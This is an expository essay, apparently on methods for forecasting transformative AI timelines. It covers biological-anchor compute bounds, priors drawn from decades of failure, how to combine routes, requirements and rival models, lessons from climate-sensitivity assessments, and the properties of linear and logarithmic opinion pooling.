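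Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, and current forecasts have moved in his direction. His example targeted the part of Cotra's model that failed. If algorithms improve threefold each year, matching AlphaGo with ten-year-old techniques would take about 59,000 times as much computation, which is much easier to believe than 16 times as much. But he also expected a new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this hasn't happened, and effective compute has continued to track progress well. The closest thing to a break came around 2024, with models that spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer. The post treats this change as too small to count, but concedes that Cotra's model had no variable for it.

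The case for the anchors is weaker. John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI on AI research. Its median moved from 2043 to 2030. The retrospective counts this in the method's favour because 2030 is close to what people now expect, but agreeing with current opinion doesn't test the method against the outcome. The table of dates above shows that, at the real growth rate, requirements ten orders of magnitude apart give dates only ten years apart, so a forecaster could have chosen the requirement badly and still got a reasonable date.

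The retrospective also says that the short-example anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the world. This seems to confuse METR's time horizon, a measure of the tasks an AI can complete, with Cotra's horizon, the length of the examples it needs in training. She thought some skills learned from short examples might carry over to long tasks. If systems trained largely to predict the next word can now do hours-long tasks, that arguably supports the short-example anchor.

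### Hard and soft bounds

A *hard* bound rules values out. The forecaster sets the probability of everything beyond the bound to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one. A *soft* bound only makes some values less likely. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each value by the chance of seeing the evidence if that value were true, then rescales in the same way.

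Cotra used both. In 2020 no company had trained a transformative model, although the reward for doing so would have been huge. She took this as proof that 10^23 operations, the size of the AlphaStar run, was not enough. Runs a little larger were affordable too, but perhaps nobody had thought them worth trying. She therefore let the strength of the evidence fade steadily on a logarithmic scale, until it disappeared at 10^27. One way to write this is to multiply the probability of a requirement of 10^24 by 1/4, that of 10^26 by 3/4, and those above 10^27 by 1. For a forecaster with the starting probabilities in the second column, the effect is:

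| Operations required | Before | Hard bound at 10^23 only | Cotra's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | 20% | 25% | 8% |
| 10^25 to 10^27 | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Above 10^27 | 40% | 50% | 67% |

The total probability before rescaling measures how well the starting distribution predicted the evidence, so it should also affect how much weight that distribution gets relative to competing distributions. In Cotra's model, the bound removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-example network's and less than 5% of the others'. The lifetime anchor's weight should therefore fall by a factor of about 1.4 relative to an anchor that lost nothing. Cotra describes the loss as almost a factor of two, and then sets the weight at 5% by judgment. That 5% already includes the penalty, so applying it again to her weights would count it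 twice.

The floor has risen since 2020. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, the largest training runs of late 2026 would be equivalent to about 10^30 operations with 2020 methods. That is above the lifetime anchor's median and within a factor of ten of the short-example network's median. Forecasts should still leave some probability below this new floor, because society takes time to change and a company could already have trained a model with transformative abilities whose effects aren't visible yet.

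### Getting a date from a bound

A forecaster who is certain that 10^41 operations would be enough still can't derive a date from that alone. With steady growth, the number of affordable operations would reach 10^41 in 2052 or 2037, depending on the rate, but it would never get there if growth stopped at 10^36. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a similar complaint about Cotra's model, calling it a wrapper around the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, any finite requirement eventually becomes affordable.

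Getting a date also requires a forecast of how much computation developers will be able to afford. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 10^41 operations would be enough, and a 60% chance that effective compute will reach that level by 2060. If the two are independent and computation is the only constraint, the milestone has at least a 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% chance of being within reach by 2060. The true figure could be much higher, because less computation might be enough, or another route such as brain emulation might work first. It could also be lower if something else, such as suitable training data, is missing.

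A lower bound on the compute requirement instead gives an upper bound on the probability. If the milestone requires at least 10^32 operations, and there is a 30% chance that developers can afford that many by 2028, then the chance of reaching it by then is at most 30%.

### What decades of failure imply

Laplace's rule of succession gives the first year of AI research an implausible 50% chance because it works as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines one success and many more failures. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, then after n real failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n). To find the chance of success within the next m trials, multiply together the chances of failing each one:

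(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. What is left is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1), so

P(success within m trials) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson counted 64 failed years by 2020 and estimated the probability of success in the 16 years to 2036. His preferred first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, gives 16/81, or 20%.

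The result depends mostly on the 1/300. Using that figure is equivalent to saying in 1956 that AI research had an even chance of succeeding within 299 years. Davidson compared AI with several groups of earlier projects. One group was ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. Another was technologies that transformed work and society, which have appeared less than once a century. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) also lists well-known mathematical conjectures among the comparisons. Davidson calls all of these arguments weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of success by 2036.

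Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computation used for the largest system, as a trial. These definitions put fewer trials in the quiet decades after 1956 and many in the coming years. His central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% when trials are based on research and to 15% when they are based on computation.

### Reweighting rival rules

Nobody knows which first-trial probability or which kind of trial is right. Davidson gives each version of the rule a starting weight, as it might have seemed in 1956, and multiplies it by the probability that version gave to what happened, namely no AGI by 2020. For yearly trials that probability is (N − 1)/(N + n − 1). Here are three versions that start with equal weight:

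| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 36% | 9% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The average chance by 2036 is 5.4% with the 2020 weights, but would be 9.5% with equal weights. The version with a high probability of early success loses nearly all its weight. The relative weights of the other two change little, because 64 failures would not be very unlikely under either.

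The same step handles the possibility that AGI can't be built. If impossibility starts with a 20% weight and the 1/300 rule has the rest, the failures raise the weight on impossibility to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. Davidson's own mixture gives 30% to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to impossibility. The resulting chance of AGI by 2036 is 8%, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% reasonable.

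Past failure is therefore good evidence against confident early forecasts, but it does little to support extremely late ones. The record alone can't justify giving AGI only a 1% chance by 2036. That forecast also requires assuming, as of 1956, that AGI would take many centuries. The method also ignores how good AI has become. It uses only the amount of research since 1956 and the lack of AGI, so it would give the same answer whether AI could barely write a sentence or was proving theorems. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be updated with other evidence.

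### Bringing an old forecast up to date

A forecast made years ago gave some probability to years that have since passed. If the milestone did not arrive in them, that probability has to go somewhere else. Write F(T) for the original chance of arrival by year T. Then

P(by T, given not by now) = (F(T) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6% when he put a hard bound on the date by assuming there would be no AGI by 2025. He recommended this adjustment to anyone who was already sure of that in 2021.

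Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* lists several of the probabilities from Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), and a curve that Epoch AI fitted to that forecast gives 10% by 2026. Suppose that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026:

| By the end of | Cotra's 2022 forecast | After no arrival by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 6% |
| 2036 | 35% | 28% |
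| 2040 | 50% | 44% |
| 2050 | 60% | 56% |

Conditioning only on the fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived moves the median from 2040 to about 2045. Most forecasters have moved to earlier dates since 2022, and they were right to, because they also saw how fast AI was improving. Conditioning on non-arrival alone ignores that evidence, so it will make any forecast later, however fast AI has improved.

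A forecaster can use both facts by splitting the old forecast into rival views of progress. Suppose it was an even mixture of a fast view, with a 20% chance of arrival by 2026 and 80% by 2036, and a slow view, with 0% by 2026 and 10% by 2036. The original chance by 2036 was then 45%. Non-arrival by 2026 lowers the weight of the fast view from 50% to 44% and the fast view's chance of arrival by 2036 from 80% to 75%, so the combined chance falls to 39%. Now suppose the improvement in AI since 2022 was four times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one. That raises the weight of the fast view to 76% and the combined chance by 2036 to 60%.

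## Choosing a formula by how the lines of evidence are related

The last calculation averaged a fast and a slow view of AI progress because only one of them could be right. Many pairs of forecasts aren't related in that way, and averaging them gives a wrong answer whatever weights the forecaster picks. Suppose one line of evidence gives a 40% chance of some event by 2035 and another gives a 20% chance of some event by then. The combined chance of the milestone could be 30%, 52% or 8%, depending on how the two events are related.

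### Rivals, routes and requirements

*Rivals* are competing accounts of the same process. Here the 40% is the chance of arrival if the first account is true, and the 20% is the chance if the second is true instead. The forecaster weights each figure by the probability that its account is the true one:

P(by T) = w₁ × P₁(by T) + w₂ × P₂(by T), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

A linear pool, one of several ways to average forecasts, gives 30% with equal weights. Cotra's anchors suit this method because each is a guess at the least computation needed to train a transformative model, and only one value can be correct.

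*Routes* are different ways to reach the milestone, any of which would do. The milestone arrives with whichever succeeds first, so it fails to arrive by 2035 only if every route fails. The chance that a route has not yet succeeded is its *survival probability*, and for independent routes these multiply:

P(by T) = 1 − (1 − P₁(by T)) × (1 − P₂(by T))

With the same two figures, that is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%.

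*Requirements* are things the milestone can't do without, such as enough computation and enough training data. It arrives with the last of them. If they are independent, the arrival probabilities themselves multiply:

P(by T) = P₁(by T) × P₂(by T)

This gives 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%.

Repeating the calculation for each year produces a timeline. If both curves have a median of 2050, their equally weighted average does too. Treating them as independent routes gives a 75% chance by 2050, while treating them as independent requirements gives 25%.

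Imagining that both events have happened usually helps to show which case applies. If the 40% and the 20% are the chances of success from scaling up today's methods and from emulating a brain, either success would have been enough. If they are the chances of getting enough computation and enough data, both were needed. If the two sources are models that give different dates for the same event, there is only one event to imagine.

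### When the events share causes

The 52% and the 8% both depend on independence, which is rarely a safe assumption. Cheaper chips help almost every route to advanced AI, and a recession would hurt almost all of them.

Suppose that AI progress in general will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. The first event has a 70% chance by 2035 if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, which averages to 40%. The second has a 35% chance if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow, which averages to 20%. Within each case the two are independent. The chance that both happen is then

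0.5 × (0.70 × 0.35) + 0.5 × (0.10 × 0.05) = 12.5%

The chance that at least one happens follows from a rule that holds for any two events:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

So it is 40% + 20% − 12.5% = 47.5%. Shared causes have made the requirements more likely to be met and the routes less likely to succeed. The extremes come when the second event can happen only if the first does, and when the two can never both happen:

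| Relation | Never both | Independent | Shared fast or slow progress | Second only with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 60% | 52% | 47.5% | 40% |
| Requirements | 0% | 8% | 12.5% | 20% |

The equally weighted rivals stay at 30% throughout, because only one of them describes the real world.

Dependence between requirements matters most when the list is long. Ten independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met by some date, have only a 35% chance of all being met. If one common cause decides all ten, the chance is still 90%. Multiplying is safe when each requirement's probability is estimated *given that the earlier ones have been met*. In the example above, with two events, the second is a sign of fast progress, so it raises the chance of the first from 40% to 62.5%, and 20% × 62.5% gives the same 12.5%.

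### Brain emulation as a route

Epoch AI's review of forecasts averages one route to AI as if it were a rival model. That route is brain emulation, one of the review's five explicit models, which the staff weighted at 3%. The model gives a 25% chance of emulation by 2050 and an 88% chance by 2100.

Emulation could succeed while machine learning fails, or the other way round, so the emulation model is not a rival forecast of machine learning. If affordable emulation would count as transformative AI, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 must be at least as high as the chance of emulation by then. The emulation model alone gives 88% by 2100, but the published average of the five models is 54%, so someone who believed the emulation model could not accept the average.

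Epoch AI clearly had little confidence in the emulation route, and said that the connection to timelines was tricky. But a low weight is an awkward way to express doubt about a route, because it shifts weight from emulation to the other models. The forecaster doubts whether emulation will arrive on the modelled schedule, so that doubt belongs in emulation's own curve.

Adding emulation as a route to every other model would be wrong too. The biological anchors model covers only trained systems, so emulation is an extra way for AI to arrive. The other three models, which work from base rates and from the pace of past discoveries, arguably cover arrival by any means, so they already include emulation. The better structure combines anchors and emulation as routes first, then averages the result with the other three as rivals:

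| Treatment of the emulation model | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| One of five rivals, with a weight of 3% | 29% | 51% |
| A route added to the anchors model only | 36% | 60% |
| The same, with emulation's probabilities halved | 32% | 55% |
| A route added to all four other models | 47% | 94% |

These figures use Epoch AI's rounded inputs and treat the routes as independent. Epoch's own averages for the first row are 27% and 54%. The formula matters less in the third row, where the forecaster is sceptical of emulation, but it still adds several points that a 3% weight leaves out.

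The anchors and emulation routes are probably not independent, because cheap computing would help both. Their combined chance by 2050 therefore lies between 47%, the figure for anchors alone, and the 60% that independence gives. The emulation model also treats its four requirements, from hardware to neuroscience, as independent, though better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If all four were equally likely to be ready by 2050, each would need a 71% chance to produce the model's 25%. If they tended to succeed or fail together, the 25% would rise towards 71%.

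Epoch AI's other worry, that success in machine learning would remove the incentive to emulate brains, matters less than it seems, because the milestone would already have been reached and the slower route could no longer affect its date. Moving money from emulation to machine learning before either works does affect the date.

### Separate observations of one quantity

The fourth relation is between observations. A measurement of past warming and a measurement of an ice age don't compete, and neither is a way of bringing anything about. Each is more probable under some values of an unknown quantity than under others. The function giving the probability of the observation for each possible value is its *likelihood*. If the observations are independent once the true value is fixed, their likelihoods multiply:

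posterior(x) ∝ prior(x) × L₁(x) × L₂(x)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the forecaster still has to rescale the result to sum to one.

This rule takes likelihoods, and published forecasts are probabilities that already contain a prior. Say two analysts start from the same prior, each sees one of two independent pieces of evidence, and they end at 40% and 20%. Multiplying their odds would count the prior twice, so the forecaster has to divide it out once:

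combined odds = (first odds × second odds) ÷ prior odds

If both analysts started at 10%, both pieces of evidence raised the probability, and together they raise it to 60%, which is higher than either analyst's answer. The combined figure is 28% if both started at 30%, and 14% if both started at 50%. Nobody can combine the 40% and the 20% this way without knowing the starting point.

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of why averaging fails here. If one observation shows that a quantity is above 3 and another shows that it is between 0 and 4, it must be between 3 and 4. The two ranges are compatible even though they look very different, and averaging them would leave probability on values that one observation has ruled out.

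They also give the example of a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 2°C. Adding an equally accurate reading from a different kind of instrument reduces the combined error to 1.4°C. A second reading from the same thermometer doesn't reduce the error at all if the thermometer is off by the same amount each time. If the second reading comes from another thermometer by the same manufacturer, how much it helps depends on why that manufacturer's thermometers go wrong, which someone would have to find out.

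### Three weak constraints on climate sensitivity

Climate science has the most experience with this calculation. *Climate sensitivity* is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and that range barely changed for decades. Most studies used one kind of evidence and couldn't rule out a value of 6°C or more.

Annan and Hargreaves (2006), in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*, argued that the upper limit looked so high because each study ignored everyone else's evidence. They described three constraints, each by a most likely value and a 95% range:

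| Evidence | Most likely | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in the 20th century | 3.0°C | 1 to 10°C |
| Cooling after volcanic eruptions | 3.0°C | 1.5 to 6°C |
| Cold at the height of the last ice age | 2.7°C | −0.6 to 6.1°C |
| All three multiplied | 2.9°C | 1.7 to 4.9°C |

In the fitted curves, the 20th-century evidence makes 6°C about half as probable as 3°C. The volcanic evidence makes it about a tenth as probable, and the ice age evidence about 15% as probable. Multiplying 0.51 × 0.10 × 0.15 gives 0.8%, so the three constraints together almost exclude 6°C, even though each alone left it a realistic possibility.

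Annan and Hargreaves then tested how robust the result was. They widened the other two constraints until both were as loose as the 20th-century one, and the chance that sensitivity exceeded 6°C stayed below 4%. They also dropped the 20th-century constraint, because the volcanic eruptions happened during that century and using both constraints might have counted the same data twice. This raised the 95th percentile for sensitivity only from 4.5 to 4.7°C. They left out two further lines of evidence, partly because these relied on models that might share the same biases.

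Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues (2010) made two objections in *Comment on “Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity”*. One was that Annan and Hargreaves had used probability distributions as if they were likelihoods, which is valid only with a uniform prior. Annan and Hargreaves had said that they were describing likelihoods by the area under the curve, but they built the ice age likelihood from probability distributions for temperature and heating, so the objection has some merit. It applies more strongly to AI timelines, where nearly all sources publish probability distributions rather than likelihoods.

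The other objection was to treating the three constraints as independent. All three used climate models, which probably shared errors, for example in how much heat the ocean absorbs. Henriksson and colleagues found that the upper end of the 95% range rose to 5.6°C without the volcanic evidence. They conceded that shared errors can also narrow a range. For example, overestimating the effect of dust would raise the 20th-century figure and lower the ice age figure, so the two errors would partly cancel.

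Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Reply to Henriksson et al.'s comment*, answered that leaving out relevant data can be expected to exaggerate uncertainty, while assuming independence can either overstate or understate it. That is a good argument against using only one source, but it doesn't show that multiplication is right. The critics' preferred figures were still well above 4.9°C, though Annan and Hargreaves could point out that even those figures were a tighter upper limit than the best estimate available in 2006.

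### The 2020 assessment

Annan and Hargreaves both worked on the assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, which had 25 authors and repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Earlier studies had used slightly different definitions of sensitivity and so appeared to disagree. The team therefore began by settling on one definition, based on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and working out how each kind of evidence related to it.

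Their three lines of evidence were the physics of individual processes such as cloud formation, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past. Multiplying them together gave a median of 3.1°C and a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, had still given a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

The team also looked for errors that could affect two lines of evidence at once. They ignored errors that would push two lines in opposite directions, because leaving those out would, if anything, make the range too wide. They found one serious possible error that would push two lines in the same direction. The process and historical evidence both rely on the assumption that long-term warming will be spread fairly evenly across the oceans, as climate models predict. Observed warming has been less even.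 If that unevenness is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both lines overestimate sensitivity.

To measure the effect, they split the error in each line into a part specific to that line and a part common to both. Treating the two lines as independent gave a 90% range of 2.2 to 6.9°C. Counting the common part only once widened it to 2.1 to 7.4°C. The change was small because the variance of the common error was several times smaller than that of the errors specific to each line. The calculation requires an estimate of the common error, and the team assumed that it made up half the variance in one of the historical corrections.

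They had no such number for mistakes nobody had thought of, so they also removed whole lines of evidence and changed the prior:

| Calculation | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.1°C | 2.3 to 4.7°C |
| Without historical warming | 2.9°C | 2.0 to 4.6°C |
| Without past climates | 3.3°C | 2.2 to 6.4°C |
| Without process evidence | 3.1°C | 2.0 to 5.2°C |
| Different prior | 3.5°C | 2.4 to 5.7°C |
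| Different prior, without process evidence | 3.7°C | 2.3 to 6.9°C |

The baseline prior treats all strengths of each climate process as equally probable, which makes very high sensitivities improbable from the start. The alternative treats all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally probable. Both sound neutral, but switching to the alternative raises the top of the range by 1.0°C with all the evidence included, and by 1.7°C without the process evidence. A prior matters more when there is less evidence to correct it, which is a concern for AI forecasting.

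Removing any single line of evidence barely changes the median, and the lower limit stays at 2.0°C or above. The upper limit is less secure, and *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) reports that the IPCC later gave it only "medium confidence".

### Lewis's objections

Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, reanalysed the assessment in 2022. He objected to letting investigators choose the prior, because the resulting ranges may not contain the truth as often as they should, so he computed a prior from the structure of the data. He also argued that the team's way of calculating likelihoods was unsound and understated the probability of high sensitivities.

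With the team's inputs, Lewis's method raised the median from 3.1 to 3.2°C and the top of the 90% range from 4.7 to about 5.05°C. He then replaced many of the inputs, partly with newer measurements and partly with readings of the old evidence that he thought were better justified. This lowered the median to 2.2°C and the top of the range to 3.2°C. The new inputs lowered the median about eight times as much as the new statistical method had raised it.

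Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest replied in 2024 that these were differences of opinion, not errors, and that they had little effect on the outcome. In *Comment on “Opinion”*, Lewis (2025) insists that he found and corrected real errors. By his own figures, the statistical corrections had little effect, but the new inputs had a large one. Neither the assessment's tests of priors nor its removal of single lines of evidence had produced a median as low as his. A reviewer who had co-written the 2024 reply asked Lewis to show the effect of each change separately. Lewis agreed that this would make the comment more useful and added a section on it.

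Multiplying lines of evidence makes a result look precise even when the inputs are disputed. Two analyses multiplied the same three lines of evidence, and their 66% ranges overlap only between 2.6 and 2.7°C.

### What timelines lack

Climate scientists can multiply the likelihoods from their different lines of evidence because all the evidence depends on one physical quantity, climate sensitivity. Given a value for sensitivity, an equation predicts how much the Earth should have warmed, and they can compare the prediction with thermometer readings. No such quantity links a survey of researchers, a count of operations in the brain and a trend in software tasks. A forecaster could invent one, perhaps "the difficulty of building transformative AI", but would then have to guess how probable each survey result would be at each level of difficulty. The date also depends on budgets and laws, which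 may change in response to the forecasts.

A second difference between the climate and AI evidence is in their errors. Temperature records come with estimates of measurement error, and ice cores and satellites have different sources of error. Even so, Sherwood and colleagues needed a great deal of expert judgment, and *Multiple constraints revisited* (2018), a conference abstract on the same problem, calls the independence of the constraints a major unresolved issue. For AI timelines, most error estimates are guesses by people who read the same reports. AI forecasters do have the advantage that some milestones will arrive and show whose forecasts were wrong, whereas climate sensitivity describes a hypothetical experiment that nobody will run on the Earth.

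Multiplying whole timelines as though they were climate constraints can give badly misleading results. Suppose one forecast is centred on 2030 and another on 2060, both bell-shaped with a standard deviation of five years. Their product is centred on 2045, a date that is very unlikely under both forecasts, yet its standard deviation is only 3.5 years. Forecasts that far apart are almost certainly rivals, and averaging them would keep both peaks.

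Multiplication suits evidence whose probability a forecaster can estimate under each rival view, such as decades without AGI or unexpectedly fast improvement in AI. A realistic forecast therefore uses several formulas. In *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, Cooke and Wielicki (2018) warn that simple rules for combining evidence easily mislead. They instead use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability attached to each link.

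Epoch AI's five models can illustrate the order of the steps. The four requirements for emulation are first combined into one curve. Adding that curve to the anchors model as a second route gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2050, which is the first view. The other three models, as a group, form the second view and give about 10%. The average of these rival views, using Epoch AI's weights, is 36%. If the progress in AI since 2022 was four times as probable on the first view as on the second, the weight of the first view rises from 52% to 81%, and the chance by 2050 rises to 51%. If the progress was only twice as probable, the chance is 44%.

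## Pooling distributions and setting the weights

After separating routes from requirements, a forecaster still has some forecasts to average. These include rival models, of which at most one is right, and the opinions of people who have each already weighed everything they know. When two timelines disagree, different ways of averaging them can give results years apart, and the weights often matter even more than the averaging method.

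### Three ways to average

Forecast i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The forecast's probability of arrival by year T is Fᵢ(T), and its density, fᵢ(T), is roughly the probability of arrival in year T.

The *linear pool*, the formula for rivals, averages the probabilities:

F(T) = w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + …

The *logarithmic pool*, which Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, call geometric pooling, multiplies the densities, with the weights as powers, and rescales the result to sum to one:

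f(T) ∝ f₁(T)^w₁ × f₂(T)^w₂ × …

For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds.

*Percentile averaging* averages years instead of probabilities. If Tᵢ(p) is the year by which forecast i reaches probability p, then

T(p) = w₁T₁(p) + w₂T₂(p) + …

With equal weights, medians of 2030 and 2050 become a median of 2040. Epidemiologists also use this rule to combine outbreak models, and *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* calls it the Vincent method.

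Now take two forecasts of the number of years until a milestone. Both are normal (bell-shaped) curves. The early one has a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 2, and the late one has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the three rules give:

| | Median wait | Standard deviation | 80% range | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 5 | 2 | 2.4 to 7.6 | 99% |
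| Late forecast | 20 | 5 | 13.6 to 26.4 | 2% |
| Linear pool | 9.3 | 8.4 | 3.3 to 24.2 | 51% |
| Logarithmic pool | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 to 10.4 | 87% |
| Percentile averaging | 12.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 to 17.0 | 24% |

The linear pool keeps both peaks, one near 5 years and one near 20. Its median falls in the low stretch between them, where the chance of arrival is about 1.4% a year, compared with 10% a year at the early peak, so someone who read only the median would plan for an unlikely date.

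The logarithmic pool has a single peak near 7 years because it gives more weight to the narrower forecast. For normal curves, each mean counts in proportion to its weight divided by its variance. The variances are 4 and 25, so with equal weights the early forecast counts 6.25 times as much as the late one, and the pooled mean is (6.25 × 5 + 20) ÷ 7.25 = 7.1. This is reasonable if the early forecaster's range is narrow because they know more. If they are merely overconfident and should have used a standard deviation of 5, the pooled mean should have been 12.5. The pool also gives only a 0.1% chance of a wait longer than 15 years, compared with 84% in the late forecast.

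Percentile averaging preserves a shape that the forecasts share (*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, 2026), so here it gives another normal curve. The result is hard to defend, because the average gives an 80% chance to the range from 8 to 17 years, while the early forecast gives it only 7% and the late one 27%. The rule works better when forecasters broadly agree and differ by a few years in either direction. It also leaves the upper percentiles undefined if any forecast includes a chance that the milestone never arrives. A forecaster who gives "never" a 20% probability has no 90th percentile, so the average has none either.

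### Updating and merging

Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and Ben gives it 50%. They then see the same news and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Their pooled forecast should arguably be the same whether they update before or after pooling, and with the logarithmic pool it is. If they pool first, the odds are 1 to 3, and the news raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%. If they update first, Ana reaches 25% and Ben 75%, and the pool is again 50%.

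The linear pool fails this test. Updating the forecasts first and then averaging them gives 50%, but pooling first gives 30%, which the news raises to 56%. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a proof that no linear pool with fixed weights always passes unless one person has all the weight.

They don't consider this a serious defect, because the weights have good reason to change. Suppose the news had a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone will arrive by 2030 and a 20% chance otherwise. Ana would then have given the news a 24% chance and Ben 40%. Multiplying the old weights by these probabilities and rescaling gives Ana 37.5% and Ben 62.5%. The weighted average of their updated forecasts is 0.375 × 25% + 0.625 × 75% = 56%, the same as pooling first. Davidson reweighted his rival rules in the same way. When the weights are probabilities that each model is true, they have to change with the evidence,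 and if they do, a linear pool updates correctly.

The linear pool has the advantage when outcomes are merged, because merging them before pooling doesn't change its result. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two people who both think there is a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling the three outcomes logarithmically puts the chance of no rain slightly above 51%, but merging the two kinds of rain first gives 50%. A linear pool gives 50% either way.

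With timelines the difference can be much larger. In the table, the logarithmic pool gives an 87% chance of arrival within ten years, calculated by pooling the density at every date and adding up the results. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for the two ten-year probabilities, 99.4% and 2.3%, gives 66% instead. Repeating that calculation for every date also produces a valid timeline, but its median is 9.3 years rather than 7.1. Anyone who publishes a "geometric" average therefore needs to say whether they pooled densities or cumulative probabilities.

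Pooling people's final forecasts is usually safer than building a forecast from pooled inputs, such as the chances of meeting each requirement. Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that there will be enough computation by some date and a 90% chance that there will be enough data, while a pessimist gives each 10%. Both consider the two requirements independent, so they put the chance of meeting both at 81% and 1%, which average to 41%. Averaging the inputs first gives 50% for each requirement, and multiplying these gives only 25%. If the optimist and the pessimist hold rival views of AI progress, 41% is the right answer, because whoever is right about computation is probably right about data too.

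### Zero as a veto

Multiplying by zero gives zero, so in a logarithmic pool a single forecaster who gives a year no chance removes it from the result. Very small probabilities do nearly the same. Suppose four people give a milestone a 30% chance by 2030, and a fifth gives a lower figure:

| Fifth forecast | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 17% |
| 0.001% | 24% | 5% |
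| 0% | 24% | 0% |

This is sometimes what the evidence requires, as Baccelli and Stewart (2023) point out in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, though statisticians usually consider it a flaw. They imagine scientists who start with the same probabilities, divide up a set of experiments, and then share their conclusions. Say a quantity is equally likely to be low, medium or high. One experiment rules out "low" and another rules out "high". The logarithmic (or geometric) pool correctly assigns all the probability to "medium", whereas the linear pool still gives "low" and "high" a 25% chance each. Under their assumptions, logarithmic pooling matches what an ideal Bayesian would learn from the scientists' announcements, while linear pooling does so only in trivial cases.

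One of those assumptions is that everyone's private information is true. In AI forecasting, a zero probability more often comes from rounding, a simulation with too few runs, or a model that leaves out a route to the milestone. A forecaster who uses the logarithmic pool should trace every zero to its cause and replace any that lacks support from a proof or observation.

### Why averaging good forecasts makes them too cautious

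A forecaster is *calibrated* if things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. The average of several calibrated forecasts is usually not calibrated.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each see a different clue that is right 80% of the time. When both clues favour the event, both forecasters say 80%, so the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds also give 80%. But each clue has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. The event therefore happens 94% of the time when the pooled forecast is 80%. The pooled forecast is too low because each forecaster correctly allowed for not knowing what the other knew, and averaging their forecasts keeps that allowance.

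The same thing happens with whole distributions. Suppose the wait for a milestone is the sum of two independent delays, and each forecaster knows the length of one and has a calibrated distribution for the other. The true date falls below the linear pool's 10th percentile only 2% of the time, and the pool's 80% range contains the date 96% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved the general result in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. If a forecast is calibrated, the outcome is equally likely to land at any of its percentiles. The outcome's percentile in a linear pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the individual forecasts, and averages bunch towards the middle. Too few outcomes therefore land in the tails, so the pool is too wide.

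Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that this underconfidence grows in proportion to the average disagreement among the forecasts. Percentile averaging is less underconfident, but it isn't calibrated either. Krüger also finds that, under a family of scoring rules that includes the most common one for probabilities, the linear pool always scores better than its members do on average, by an amount equal to their disagreement.

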